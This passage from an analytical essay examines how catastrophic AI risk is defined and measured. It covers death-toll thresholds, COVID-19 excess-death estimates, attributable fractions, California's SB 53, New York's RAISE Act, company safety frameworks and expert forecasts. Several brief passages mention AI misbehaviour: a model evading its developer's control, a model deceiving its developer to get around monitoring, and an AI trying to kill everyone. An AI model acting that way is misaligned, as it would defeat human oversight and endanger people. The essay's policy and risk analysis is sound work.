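The escalation argument needs two numbers that even a good exponent would not provide. The first is how often events reach ten million deaths. For wars, Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of at least one with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, but no comparable record exists for AI. The second is the chance that one disaster helps to cause a later one. The calculation covers only how large a single disaster becomes, so a 10% chance of reaching 830 million deaths cannot be read as a 10% chance of escalation.

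### Why the calculation can't reach extinction

The formula does not give a realistic probability of extinction, because a power law has no upper limit. With a = 0.5, it gives a 3.5% chance that an event above ten million deaths kills at least 8.3 billion people, the whole world population. Nearly all of that 3.5% comes from death tolls larger than the world population, which are impossible.

Cirillo and Taleb recognize the problem and transform the death tolls before fitting their curve. If Y is the number of deaths, L the smallest event that counts and H the world population, they work with

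φ(Y) = L − H × log[(H − Y)/(H − L)].

The transformation changes almost nothing for most disasters. With their 2020 population of 7.7 billion, 830 million deaths become about 880 million. As Y approaches H, however, φ(Y) goes to infinity, and the probability that everyone dies falls to zero. The choice of equation therefore determines whether the chance of extinction is 3.5%, as in the simple formula, or zero, as in the transformed one.

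The historical data aren't enough to show which equation is right. Cirillo and Taleb put the largest epidemics at about 150 million deaths, and the deadliest war in Clauset's data has 16.6 million battle deaths. Even the 830 million in the table is far above both. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, calls Cirillo and Taleb's transformation ad hoc and unphysical, and offers alternatives that Corral admits are also ad hoc. Corral thinks the real problem is that history has too few giant epidemics to tell the candidate curves apart.

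A log-normal curve, for instance, fits the epidemic data almost as well as a power law and makes the most extreme events less likely, but it still has a very long tail. When COVID-19 had killed about a million people, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) calculated an expected final toll of 109 million under the log-normal and an infinite one under the power law. The paper presents this purely as a mathematical exercise, and the results are a reason for caution about using such curves to forecast a particular disaster.

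The processes that make disasters grow may also change in the largest disasters. Clauset and colleagues found that very large civil wars tend to become less intense, perhaps because a single country runs short of people who can fight. Wars between states showed no such tendency, although the world's population still limits their size. An AI trying to kill everyone would not need human soldiers, and it might either fail early or succeed completely, with few outcomes in between. In that case, a curve based on wars would underestimate the chance of extinction. If limits like those on civil wars applied instead, the curve would overestimate it. The record of past disasters does not show which error is larger.

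Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of a low extinction risk than it seems, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Bostrom and Ćirković call this an observation selection effect and count it among the special difficulties of assessing existential risk.

Finally, death tolls are the wrong measure for some existential catastrophes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as "a family of endpoints" rather than the far end of a single scale of damage. The endpoints are extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse and permanent human disempowerment. The last two depend on whether a loss is permanent, which a death toll can't show.

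## Which deaths count towards ten million

The ten-million-death definition does not include rules for counting deaths, so whether an event meets it depends on four choices. The first is where the event begins and ends, for instance whether a famine that follows a war is part of the war. The second is the period covered, since a slow harm can reach almost any total if the count runs long enough. The third is whether to include indirect deaths, such as those of patients who could not get treatment because hospitals were full. The fourth is how much of the toll to attribute to each cause when several worked together.

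### COVID-19 on both sides of the line

Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO) between 2020 and 2023, which is below the ten-million threshold. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* estimates 22.1 million excess deaths over the same period, more than twice the threshold.

The gap has two sources. Many people died of the disease without a test or a correct death certificate. Others died because of the pandemic but not of the virus, such as people who died of heart attacks after staying away from crowded hospitals. Counts of COVID-19 deaths exclude this second group by definition. For surveillance, a death from COVID-19 has to follow a compatible illness in a probable or confirmed case, with no full recovery between the illness and death and no clear alternative cause such as an injury.

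Including unrecorded deaths from COVID-19 seems to be enough to bring the pandemic's toll above ten million, even without the indirect deaths. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025) puts deaths from the disease itself at 18.0 million for 2020 to 2023, with an uncertainty range of 17.2 to 18.7 million. The estimate comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, a separate research effort that assigns deaths to causes.

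Whether a disaster passes the threshold can depend on the period over which deaths are counted. By WHO's figures, 2021 passes alone, with 10.4 million excess deaths. None of the other three years does, although together they add up to 11.7 million. The Global Burden of Disease figures put 2021 at 9.4 million, so no single year passes, and COVID-19 would not count as a catastrophe by this definition if each year were treated as a separate event. Hardly anyone would separate the years, because one virus caused the whole disaster, but the boundaries of other disasters are less obvious.

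It can also take a long time to find out whether an event has killed ten million people. More than a year into the covid-19 pandemic, the death toll was still too uncertain to tell. In May 2021, The Economist's model gave a central estimate of 10.2 million deaths, with a 95% chance that the true figure lay between 7.1 and 12.7 million, according to Medical Brief, a South African health news site.

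### How researchers estimate excess deaths

The Economist's *The pandemic's true death toll* points out that counting excess deaths doesn't require sorting deaths by type. This is a large advantage because most deaths worldwide have no usable diagnosis. WHO has meaningful information on the cause of only about 12 million of the roughly 61 million deaths in 2023.

The difficult part is the baseline, the number of deaths to expect without the crisis, because nobody can observe it. One widely used method, which Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, applied to 32 countries, fits a simple equation to the deaths of 2015 to 2019:

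deaths in week t of year Y = α_t + β × Y + random error.

The term α_t accounts for the season, since more people die in winter, and β accounts for the trend from year to year. Researchers extend the equation to 2020 and beyond to estimate the expected deaths for each week, then subtract these from the actual deaths and add up the differences.

The baseline includes a trend because deaths rise every year in a growing and ageing population, even when nothing goes wrong. An average of past years therefore makes an ordinary year look unusually deadly. Our World in Data's *Excess mortality during the Coronavirus pandemic (COVID-19)* at first used the average of the previous five years as its baseline but later abandoned it.

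To compare countries, researchers often divide excess deaths by expected deaths and call the result a P-score. Worldwide it was 6.2% in 2020 and 17.9% in 2021, by WHO's figures. In Peru it was 97% over the two years combined, so almost twice the expected number of people died.

WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) explains that excess deaths are a net figure, made up of direct and indirect deaths minus the deaths that the response to the pandemic prevented. For example, fewer people died on the roads or of seasonal flu during lockdowns. WHO also removes deaths from unrelated crises, such as wars and extreme weather. A few countries had fewer deaths than expected, and a country can have more confirmed COVID-19 deaths than excess deaths, as France did in 2020 and 2021.

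Much of the world total for COVID-19 excess deaths comes from models, because many countries lack the data. For *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues had national monthly death counts for only 100 countries, including just 6 of the 47 in WHO's Africa region. For countries without data, they predicted deaths from factors such as the share of positive tests, the strictness of lockdowns and the prevalence of diabetes. For India, they had figures from 17 of 36 states and territories, and they estimated 4.74 million excess deaths, with a range of 3.31 to 6.45 million. The range for India alone is 3.14 million deaths wide, almost a third of the ten-million threshold.

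Even in countries with good records, the choice of baseline can greatly change the estimate of excess deaths. Msemburi and colleagues first estimated 195,000 for Germany using their standard method, but an adjustment for supposedly missing records had distorted the trend. After they corrected it, the estimate fell to 122,000. *Assessing COVID-19-Related Excess Mortality Using Multiple Approaches* estimated between 164,000 and 193,000 excess deaths in Italy in 2020 and 2021, while an earlier study in *The Lancet* estimated 259,000.

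Excess deaths can also be undercounted if the baseline includes years the disaster had already affected. Norway's public health institute found no excess deaths in 2024, but its reference years included 2023, when mortality was already high. *Excess all-cause mortality in Norway in 2024* (White, Nygaard and colleagues, 2025) used only years before the pandemic and found 2,898. The longer a harm lasts, the harder it is to find recent years that it did not affect.

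None of this changes the conclusion that COVID-19 killed more than ten million people. For 2020 and 2021, Msemburi and colleagues estimated 14.83 million excess deaths (range 13.23 to 16.58 million), and IHME (2022), a health research institute in Seattle, estimated 18.2 million. The estimates differ by more than three million, but both are well above ten million. If the true toll had been nine or eleven million, estimates that far apart could have fallen on opposite sides of the threshold.

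Counting indirect deaths also affects the escalation argument. People who die because hospitals are overwhelmed or food deliveries stop are partly victims of strained institutions, which are part of what global turbulence means. An event that reaches ten million only through such deaths has already produced some turbulence by the time it qualifies as a catastrophe, so the argument's second step, from catastrophe to turbulence, becomes partly true by definition. Reporting direct and indirect deaths separately would make that step easier to test, but the data for COVID-19 often don't allow it. IHME said in 2022 that working out the two shares needed further research.

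### Past disasters above the threshold

Bostrom and Cirkovic give no death tolls for the past disasters on their list. The table covers five of those disasters and adds COVID-19. The ranges for the older events are rough and include only commonly cited estimates.

| Event | Approximate deaths | Main reasons for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Taiping Rebellion, 1851–1864 | 20–70 million | Famine and disease; unreliable population records |
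| First World War, 1914–1918 | 15–22 million | Civilian deaths from hunger and disease |
| Influenza pandemic, 1918–1920 | 17–100 million | Deaths in places that kept few records |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 50–85 million | Civilian deaths, especially in China and the Soviet Union |
| Great Leap Forward famine, about 1959–1961 | 15–55 million | The number of deaths expected without the famine |
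| COVID-19, 2020–2023 | 7–22 million | Reported deaths or excess deaths |

All five older disasters pass the threshold even on low estimates, but the First World War does so only because the count includes civilians. Estimates of its military deaths run from about nine to eleven million, so a count of soldiers alone could fall on either side of ten million.

Bostrom and Cirkovic say they could add innumerable other cases, "depending on how various misfortunes and chronic conditions are individuated and classified". Their own list depends on such choices. It lists both the Second World War and the Nazi genocides, although most totals for the war already include the genocides' victims. It treats the famines of British India as one entry, though they were separate and spread over more than a century, and does the same with the deaths of native Americans from smallpox and other diseases after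 Europeans arrived.

The list also separates the 1918 influenza from the First World War, even though crowded camps and troopships helped the virus spread. That seems right for studying pandemics, but someone studying the war's effects might want to include at least some of the influenza deaths. Because the boundaries depend on the purpose, a count of "catastrophes per century" means little unless the person counting has fixed them in advance.

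### A pandemic that AI made more likely

Suppose a person uses an AI system to help start a pandemic that kills 20 million people. The death toll exceeds the ten-million threshold, but it is less clear that AI caused the deaths, because the person might have succeeded without help, or a natural pandemic might have happened instead.

Epidemiologists have a measure for this kind of problem, the attributable fraction. If p1 is the probability of a harm with some cause present and p0 is the probability without it, the fraction is

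(p1 − p0)/p1.

Suppose the chance of a pandemic killing 20 million people is 0.5% a year without AI and 1% a year with it. The attributable fraction is (1 − 0.5)/1, so AI accounts for half of the risk. The expected toll rises from 100,000 deaths a year to 200,000, and the extra 100,000 are attributable to AI.

In most years, nobody dies in such a pandemic. The 100,000 is an average over many years without one and the rare years in which one kills 20 million people. Over a century, the chance of at least one such pandemic rises from about 39% to about 63%. The ten-million threshold applies to the deaths in the event, which are twice the threshold, so a yearly average below ten million doesn't show that AI poses no catastrophic risk.

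It makes more sense to use the whole death toll, rather than the toll multiplied by AI's share, to decide whether the event was a catastrophe. The attributable fraction is better used to say how much of the risk of such events comes from AI. If the toll were multiplied by AI's share, this pandemic would only just count, since half of 20 million is exactly ten million, but one that killed 18 million would not. This is an odd result, because the pandemic either would or would not have happened without AI, and AI did not cause half of each death.

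The fraction describes pandemics in general, and evidence about a particular one can change it. If investigators found that the virus had come from an animal market, AI's share would fall to about zero. If they traced the outbreak to the person with the AI system, they would need new values of p1 and p0 for that person's chances of success with and without the system. The fraction could be highest for the people least likely to succeed. With invented figures, an expert with a laboratory might have chances of 50% and 45%, which gives a fraction of 10%, while a beginner might have chances of 2% and 0.1%, which gives 95%.

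The formula can also hide harm when AI prevents some pandemics and causes others. Suppose better vaccines cut the original risk from 0.5% to 0.25% a year, while misuse adds 0.25%. The total is still 0.5%, so the attributable fraction is zero, even though misuse would cause half of the pandemics. Zero is the right answer for someone deciding whether the world is better off with AI, but it is badly misleading for someone deciding whether misuse needs preventing.

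### A war that began with a false warning

Suppose an automated warning system mistakes a harmless signal for incoming missiles, and the government that relies on it launches a real attack. Weapons kill six million people in a few weeks. Another eight million die of hunger, cold and untreated illness over the next two years. The war crosses the ten-million threshold only if the count includes indirect deaths and continues long enough after the fighting. A count limited to battle deaths, as in the war data Clauset used, would fall far below the threshold.

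The share of the war attributable to the error depends on how likely war was without it. In a calm year, the chance of war that week might have been close to zero, so almost all of the risk came from the false alarm. If the alarm came during a crisis that already had a 30% chance of ending in war, and made war certain, the attributable fraction is 70%.

Officials who could have checked the warning but did not are also a cause. If a check would have stopped the attack, the failure to check has an attributable fraction as high as the error's. Attributable fractions for different causes can therefore add up to more than 100%, and a high figure for the machine does not excuse the people who trusted it.

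Clauset and colleagues found that later escalation plays a role in a war's size, so what starts a war may also explain little about how large it becomes. If a false alarm led to a first exchange that killed 50,000 people, and commanders then made deliberate decisions that killed millions, p1 and p0 should be the chances of a war that large with and without the false alarm, not the chances of a war of any size.

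### A depression with no victims to identify

Chin distinguishes AI's first-order effects, such as mass unemployment from automation, from the second-order effects that follow, such as political instability and social breakdown. A severe depression might also raise death rates through poverty, suicide and cuts to health care. Death certificates would not list AI as the cause of these deaths, so estimating excess deaths would be the only practical way to count them.

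Estimates of excess deaths might not be precise enough to detect a depression that kills ten million people over a decade. If about 61 million people die in a normal year, those deaths would raise mortality by about 1.6%. Msemburi and colleagues put the worldwide excess for 2020 at 8.0% of expected deaths, and WHO's newer figure is 6.2%. That revision of 1.8 percentage points is larger than the depression's effect would be, even though 2020 is one of the most closely studied years in history.

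A depression would also prevent some deaths. As in the lockdowns, people who travelled less would die less often in traffic. After a few years, statisticians who based expected deaths on recent experience would be using depression years as the baseline, as happened on a small scale in Norway. A depression could kill ten million people in this sense without anyone being able to show it, or be blamed for ten million excess deaths that were only an error in the forecast of expected deaths.

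The victims' ages might also differ from those in a pandemic. COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021 were most numerous among people aged 70 to 74. Madden quotes a reference table in which a death at 20 takes away about 69 years of life and a death at 80 about 13. Ten million deaths at 20 would therefore take away over five times as many years of life as ten million at 80, but the threshold counts them equally.

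### Small errors over several decades

Imagine that hospitals around the world use AI systems to decide which patients need urgent treatment, and that mistakes by these systems cause 300,000 deaths a year. The total would pass ten million in the 34th year. Each year's deaths would be only about 0.5% of the world total, too few to stand out in statistics on excess deaths.

Some existing harms cause more than ten million deaths but are hard to call events. *Causes of Excess Deaths in the US Compared With Other High-Income Countries* calculates that from 1999 to 2022 the United States had 12.7 million more deaths than it would have had at the death rates of 17 other rich countries. This excess has no clear beginning, since it was already about 346,000 a year in 1999, and it is measured against other countries, not against life before some disaster. Air pollution contributed to an estimated 6.6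 million deaths in 2021, according to CMM's *WHO Urges Stronger Health Systems and Better Data*, a rate of about ten million every eighteen months.

Attribution also becomes harder, because thousands of hospitals might use systems from dozens of companies, and some deaths might result from interactions between those systems. Chin notes that such harms may not be traceable to any single agent. Researchers might still be able to estimate the effect of AI as a whole by comparing patients in hospitals that use it with similar patients elsewhere.

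That comparison would give a net figure. If the same systems made 300,000 fatal mistakes a year but saved 500,000 patients whom doctors would have lost, deaths would fall by 200,000 a year and there would be no excess. A regulator looking for dangerous faults would still want to know about the 300,000. But it would be perverse to call the result a catastrophe after 34 years, when the fatal mistakes would have passed ten million but total deaths would be 6.8 million lower than without the systems.

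Without the offsetting benefit, the errors would eventually meet a threshold that required only ten million deaths. They fit the idea of a global catastrophe much less well, and they are a poor starting point for the escalation argument, which depends on a shock large enough to strain governments and international agreements. A pandemic that killed ten million people in one winter could do that, but the same number of deaths spread over 34 years might not even be reported in the news.

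## Other thresholds used for AI harm

Under California law, an AI incident can be catastrophic if it seriously injures more than 50 people, even if nobody dies. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity, which today would be about 830 million people. Each definition suits its purpose, since California's legislators wanted early warning of dangerous incidents and the tournament's organizers wanted forecasts of the very worst ones. A probability estimated for one definition doesn't apply to the other.

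### California's 50-person line

California's SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

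- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The model doesn't have to be the main cause. The definitions set no percentage for "materially", so lawyers could argue over whether a model that accounted for a tenth of the risk qualifies. The law also excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, and harm from lawful activity of the federal government.

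Under these conditions, a disaster can kill far more than 50 people and still fall outside the definition. If AI triage systems in thousands of hospitals made 300,000 fatal mistakes a year, the deaths would not come from a single incident, and the mistakes would probably not match any item on the list. A depression that followed mass automation would be excluded for the same reasons. If a false alarm from an AI warning system led the United States to launch a lawful attack, the exclusion for federal activity might apply. California's threshold is 200,000 times lower than ten million deaths, but some disasters that kill more than ten million people would still not meet its definition.

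SB 53 does not prohibit companies from releasing models that pose a catastrophic risk. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for assessing and reducing such risks, and summarize their assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

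Some critical safety incidents involve no casualties. For example, a model might deceive its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law's opening findings describe a need to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks, and a low threshold makes sense for that purpose.

There is less reason to think that 50 in particular is the right number. In July 2025, an analysis for the California State Assembly put SB 53's threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By September, another Assembly analysis put it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, with the dollar figure unchanged. Halving only the number of people looks more like bargaining than calculation. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to reconsider every year which models and developers the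 law should cover, but the definitions it must review don't include "catastrophic risk".

### New York's change of definition

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (RAISE Act, 2025) originally used "critical harm" to mean the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

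The original act also explained causation in more detail than California's. If a person used a model to do harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on March 27, 2026. The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the final version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

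The amending bill, the New York State Senate's S. 8828, repealed the original text and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to just over 50, but it also removed the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models and reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Developers now have to publish, assess and report, and they must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

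The lower threshold therefore does not mean a stricter law. When crossing a threshold bars a company from selling its product, the company has a strong reason to fight for a high one. Disclosure burdens companies much less, so legislators can require it at a lower level of harm.

S. 8828 also specifies that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. Without this rule, an embarrassing but harmless failure at a large listed company could qualify as a catastrophe if it reduced the company's market value by a billion dollars.

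### A federal law without a number

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, codified in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It gives no figure for deaths or financial losses. It defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction only, so a permanent worldwide dictatorship would not be existential under this law.

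ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) summarizes an earlier Senate version, which covered events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy" civilization. The enacted definition omits "destroy", but this can hardly matter in practice because destroying civilization would also significantly harm it.

The act can work without a numerical threshold because it places no duties on companies. It tells the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of such risks and report to Congress every ten years. Its examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and emerging technologies. Officials can study a borderline case even if they disagree about whether it qualifies, but a company facing a fine would need to know in advance whether the case counted.

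This law's wording is the closest of the three to the loose definition Bostrom and Ćirković gave in 2008. It also fits the escalation argument better than California's, because an event that sets back civilization worldwide would almost certainly strain institutions and international cooperation, while one that injures 51 people usually would not.

### What AI companies count as severe

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined "catastrophic risks" with nearly the same figures, as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it. Both thresholds are far above California's 50 people and far below ten million deaths.

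In practice, the companies base decisions on what a model can do, because they can test that but not how many people would die if someone misused the model. OpenAI's framework has a "High" level for a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for one that could open unprecedented new routes. The two levels differ in the kind of danger rather than the number of expected deaths.

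Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The definition doesn't include a number of deaths. A level might involve substantial help with a biological weapon, for example.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) revises the company's thresholds for models that automate AI research and for those that help develop novel biological and chemical weapons. It separately assesses catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. For some kinds of misalignment, it distinguishes reversible from irreversible threats and argues that safeguards would probably mitigate both.

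Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of Anthropic's risk report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing.

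A rating of "low" is hard to interpret without a severity and a probability. A 1% chance per year of an accident that kills 50 people would be low by the standards of many industries, but few people would call the same chance of ten million deaths low, since it would mean 100,000 expected deaths a year. Companies that fall under SB 53 also need to distinguish between two casualty thresholds, because their legal assessments have to cover risks of more than 50 casualties even if their own policies are mainly about thousands.

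### Thresholds in surveys of experts

Researchers who ask for probabilities need a threshold that excludes small accidents. Otherwise, nearly everyone will answer that one is going to happen, and the researchers will learn little about the worst cases. A death toll also lets people check later whether the forecast came true.

A Delphi study of 272 experts used a threshold of more than one million deaths or $100 billion in damage. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. This is meant to let them learn from each other's reasons without deferring to whoever is most famous or talks the most. The process can bring their answers closer together, but agreement doesn't make the answers accurate, especially about events that have never happened.

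A million deaths is a tenth of the number in Sotala's definition. An AI disaster is at least as likely to pass one million deaths as ten million, so any estimate from a study that uses the lower threshold is an upper limit for catastrophic AI risk in Sotala's sense. How much to reduce the estimate depends on the distribution of disaster sizes, which is unknown. With the exponent of 0.53 that Clauset found for wars, about 30% of events above one million deaths would also pass ten million. With an exponent of 1.5, as for single attacks, about 3% would. These conversions apply only to events that qualify by their death toll, since an event that qualified by doing $100 billion of damage might have killed nobody.

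*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and 80 experts on various risks. They made forecasts alone, then revised them after exchanging arguments in teams. A catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, which excludes harms that build up over decades. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors.

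The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of extinction caused by AI. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. Dividing the medians suggests that superforecasters expected about 18% of such catastrophes to end in extinction, and AI experts 25%. These figures are rough because the median of a ratio need not equal the ratio of the medians. They are also weak evidence about escalation, since the same event could kill a tenth of humanity and then everyone else, without any later AI project.

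The forecasts date from 2022, and AI has advanced much faster than most participants expected. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025. This is a reason to rely less on their view of how much could happen by 2100, but it doesn't show that their estimate of catastrophe was too low, since fast progress in mathematics is not the same as danger.

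### How many dollars equal one death

Many of these definitions set one threshold for deaths and another for financial damage, and an event qualifies by meeting either. Dividing the financial threshold by the death threshold gives an implied monetary value per death.

| Definition | People | Money | Dollars per person | What the line is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and New York from 2027 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million | Assessment and reporting |
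| Original RAISE Act | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | $10 million | A ban on unreasonable risks |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | Roughly $100 million | Choosing safeguards |
| Delphi study | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion | $100,000 | Asking experts for judgements |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million killed | $10 trillion | $1 million | A clear case of a global catastrophe |
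| Sotala | 10 million or more killed | None | None | Defining a major strategic advantage |
| Persuasion Tournament | More than 10% of humanity killed | None | None | Forecasting extreme disasters |

The rates differ by a factor of about a thousand, and probably nobody meant them as prices for a human life. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. California's rate of $20 million per person is fairly close to this, but its 50 people may be injured rather than dead. If most casualties in a typical incident survived, the implied rate per death would be much higher.

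The ratio does show which half of a definition a disaster is likely to meet first. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people in 2005 and did about $125 billion of damage, or more than $60 million per death. An AI-caused disaster of that size would meet the Delphi study's damage threshold with less than 0.2% of the deaths in its death threshold. It would fall far below both of the 2008 figures.

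By contrast, the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. With 22.1 million excess deaths, that is about $620,000 per death. By these estimates, the pandemic passed both the $10 trillion and the ten-million-death marks, which suggests that Bostrom and Ćirković chose a reasonable pair of numbers for very large disasters.

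A high rate cannot apply to disasters of every size. At $20 million per death, ten million deaths would correspond to $200 trillion, well above the world's yearly economic output. So a law about small incidents can use a higher rate than a definition of global catastrophe without contradicting it. The Delphi study's rate is harder to explain this way, because it is a tenth of the 2008 rate even though the study's death threshold is lower. At the 2008 rate of $1 million per death, its financial threshold would have been $1 trillion.

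Anyone who reports that experts expect an AI catastrophe should say whether financial damage could qualify, because most people who hear "catastrophe" next to "a million deaths" will picture deaths rather than a cyberattack that cost $100 billion.

### Limits that fall as the death toll rises

A severity threshold doesn't specify how often people would accept an event of that size. Industrial safety regulators address this by setting a maximum frequency for each death toll, which falls as the toll rises. Plotted on a graph, these limits are often called a tolerability curve or F-N criterion.

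The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gave one point on such a curve in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 per year. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, and HSE based it on the level of risk people had been willing to accept from the oil and gas installations on Canvey Island in the Thames Estuary. California's use of the same number, 50, is a coincidence.

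Extending the limit to larger accidents requires a choice about how fast it should fall. If F(N) is the highest tolerable yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more, then

F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N)^b.

With b = 1, the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. Ten million is 200,000 times 50, so the tolerable frequency is 200,000 times lower, or once in a billion years. A proportional limit gives every death equal weight, in small and large accidents alike. It therefore allows the same expected number of deaths, about 0.023 a year, from each tenfold range of accident sizes.

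The Netherlands has used b = 2 for hazardous sites, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. The usual reason is that a large accident does damage beyond the individual deaths, such as overwhelming hospitals or destroying a community. From HSE's starting point, b = 2 would allow ten million deaths once in 200 trillion years. Someone who believes in escalation has a reason to prefer this steeper curve, because one disaster that kills ten million people could endanger everyone else in a way that 200,000 separate accidents with 50 deaths each might not.

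Estimates of AI risk exceed both limits. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI disaster killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, or about one chance in 3,600 per year. That is more often than HSE would tolerate for an accident with 50 deaths at one industrial site. The proportional limit for a tenth of humanity is about once in 80 billion years, and the estimate is more than twenty million times higher.

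This comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because HSE's limit covers one site while the forecast covers a whole technology, and because AI could bring enormous benefits to the people it puts at risk. But even if the world had a million AI installations, each at HSE's limit, such a disaster would be expected only once in 80,000 years, about 22 times less often than the superforecasters estimated.

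A better objection is that nobody could verify the limit. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that something happens less than once in a billion years would take about three billion years without it happening. Engineers normally avoid this problem by breaking an accident into parts and testing each part, as in the fault trees that Barrett and Baum adapted for AI. This works well for valves and pumps with known failure rates, but much less well for a new kind of AI, whose failures might not be independent and might include some that engineers haven't thought of.

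Natural pandemics also exceed the limit by a huge margin. In little more than a century, at least three pandemics have each killed more than ten million people: the 1918 influenza, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. Tolerability curves are meant for risks that people create and could choose not to create, so the danger from natural pandemics doesn't make an equally large one from AI acceptable. But it does show that a limit of one in a billion years is extremely demanding. The limit seems more useful as a warning about scale than as a rule a regulator could enforce.

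### Whether a low line protects against large disasters

A duty can apply to a risk before any harm happens, so the usual argument for a low threshold, that it lets people act before a disaster, is only partly right. A law could require companies to assess the risk of ten million deaths before any such deaths occurred. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk in terms of what might happen.

The case for a lower threshold is much stronger for reporting. SB 53 requires developers to report harm when a catastrophic risk becomes real, and a duty to report a disaster only after ten million deaths would be useless. A smaller incident might reveal the same weakness in time to fix it. If a model helped someone make a pathogen that killed 60 people, and the toll stayed that low only because the pathogen spread poorly, investigators would learn a lot about how a much worse attack could happen.

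A low threshold is also easier to apply. Officials can usually find out within days whether an accident has killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. Researchers needed more than a year to say with any confidence that COVID-19 deaths had passed ten million, which is too long for a court to wait when deciding whether a company missed a 15-day deadline.

However, preventing small incidents doesn't necessarily prevent large ones. Suppose an AI system just meets HSE's limit, with one accident of 50 or more deaths every 5,000 years. Whether it also meets the proportional limit at ten million deaths depends on how much rarer its larger accidents are. If they followed the exponent of 0.53 that Clauset found for wars, an accident with ten million deaths would happen about once in 3.2 million years, some 300 times more often than the limit allows. With the exponent of about 1.5 for single attacks,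 the frequency would be far below the limit. Clauset's curve starts at about 7,000 deaths, so extending it down to 50 is speculative, but it is clear that a system can meet the limit for small accidents and far exceed it for large ones if the large ones are only a little rarer.

Harms that cross the same low threshold may also have different causes. Better fraud detection might prevent most billion-dollar thefts by AI systems but do nothing to prevent engineered pandemics. A regulator who only counted the catastrophic incidents a company avoided would reward it for working on the thefts, because they are more common. The complaint that low thresholds group very different harms together is most convincing here, because the grouping could change what people work on.

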